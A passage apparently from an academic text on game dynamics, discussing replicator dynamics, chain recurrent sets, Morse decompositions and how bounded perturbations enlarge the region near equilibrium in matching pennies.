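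Biggar and colleagues propose defining the meaning of a game by where replicator dynamics take the players from each distribution of starting points. This is a reasonable way to predict play. In the prisoner's dilemma it would give mutual defection, which is the correct prediction whether or not anyone regards defection as a goal. A goal must also exclude some states, and Flint accordingly requires the target set to be small. Biggar and Shames likewise note that the entire strategy space would satisfy their formal requirements for a solution but would not be enlightening.

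A small change to a game can also change the size of a component abruptly. In continuous time, any penalty for departing from 50%, however small, shrinks the component in matching pennies from the whole square to the equilibrium. Milionis and colleagues call the chain recurrent set "brittle" for this kind of reason, since equations for people's behaviour are only rough approximations. They recommend a coarser description called a Morse decomposition, which is a finite number of separate invariant sets, ordered so that every trajectory outside them runs from a higher set to a lower one.

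Another way to soften the change is to fix the size of the errors instead of letting it shrink to zero. Suppose Ann and Bob follow the gradient rule with a charge of strength e, and the opponent may shift their probabilities by ε once per unit of time. For small e, the opponent can then keep the pair up to about ε/e from the equilibrium. With ε = 0.001, that distance is about 0.02 when e is 0.05, but 0.5 when e is 0.002, far enough for a player to show the same side every time. The target now grows gradually as the damping weakens, but its size depends on the errors the players actually face, which their learning equations do not include.
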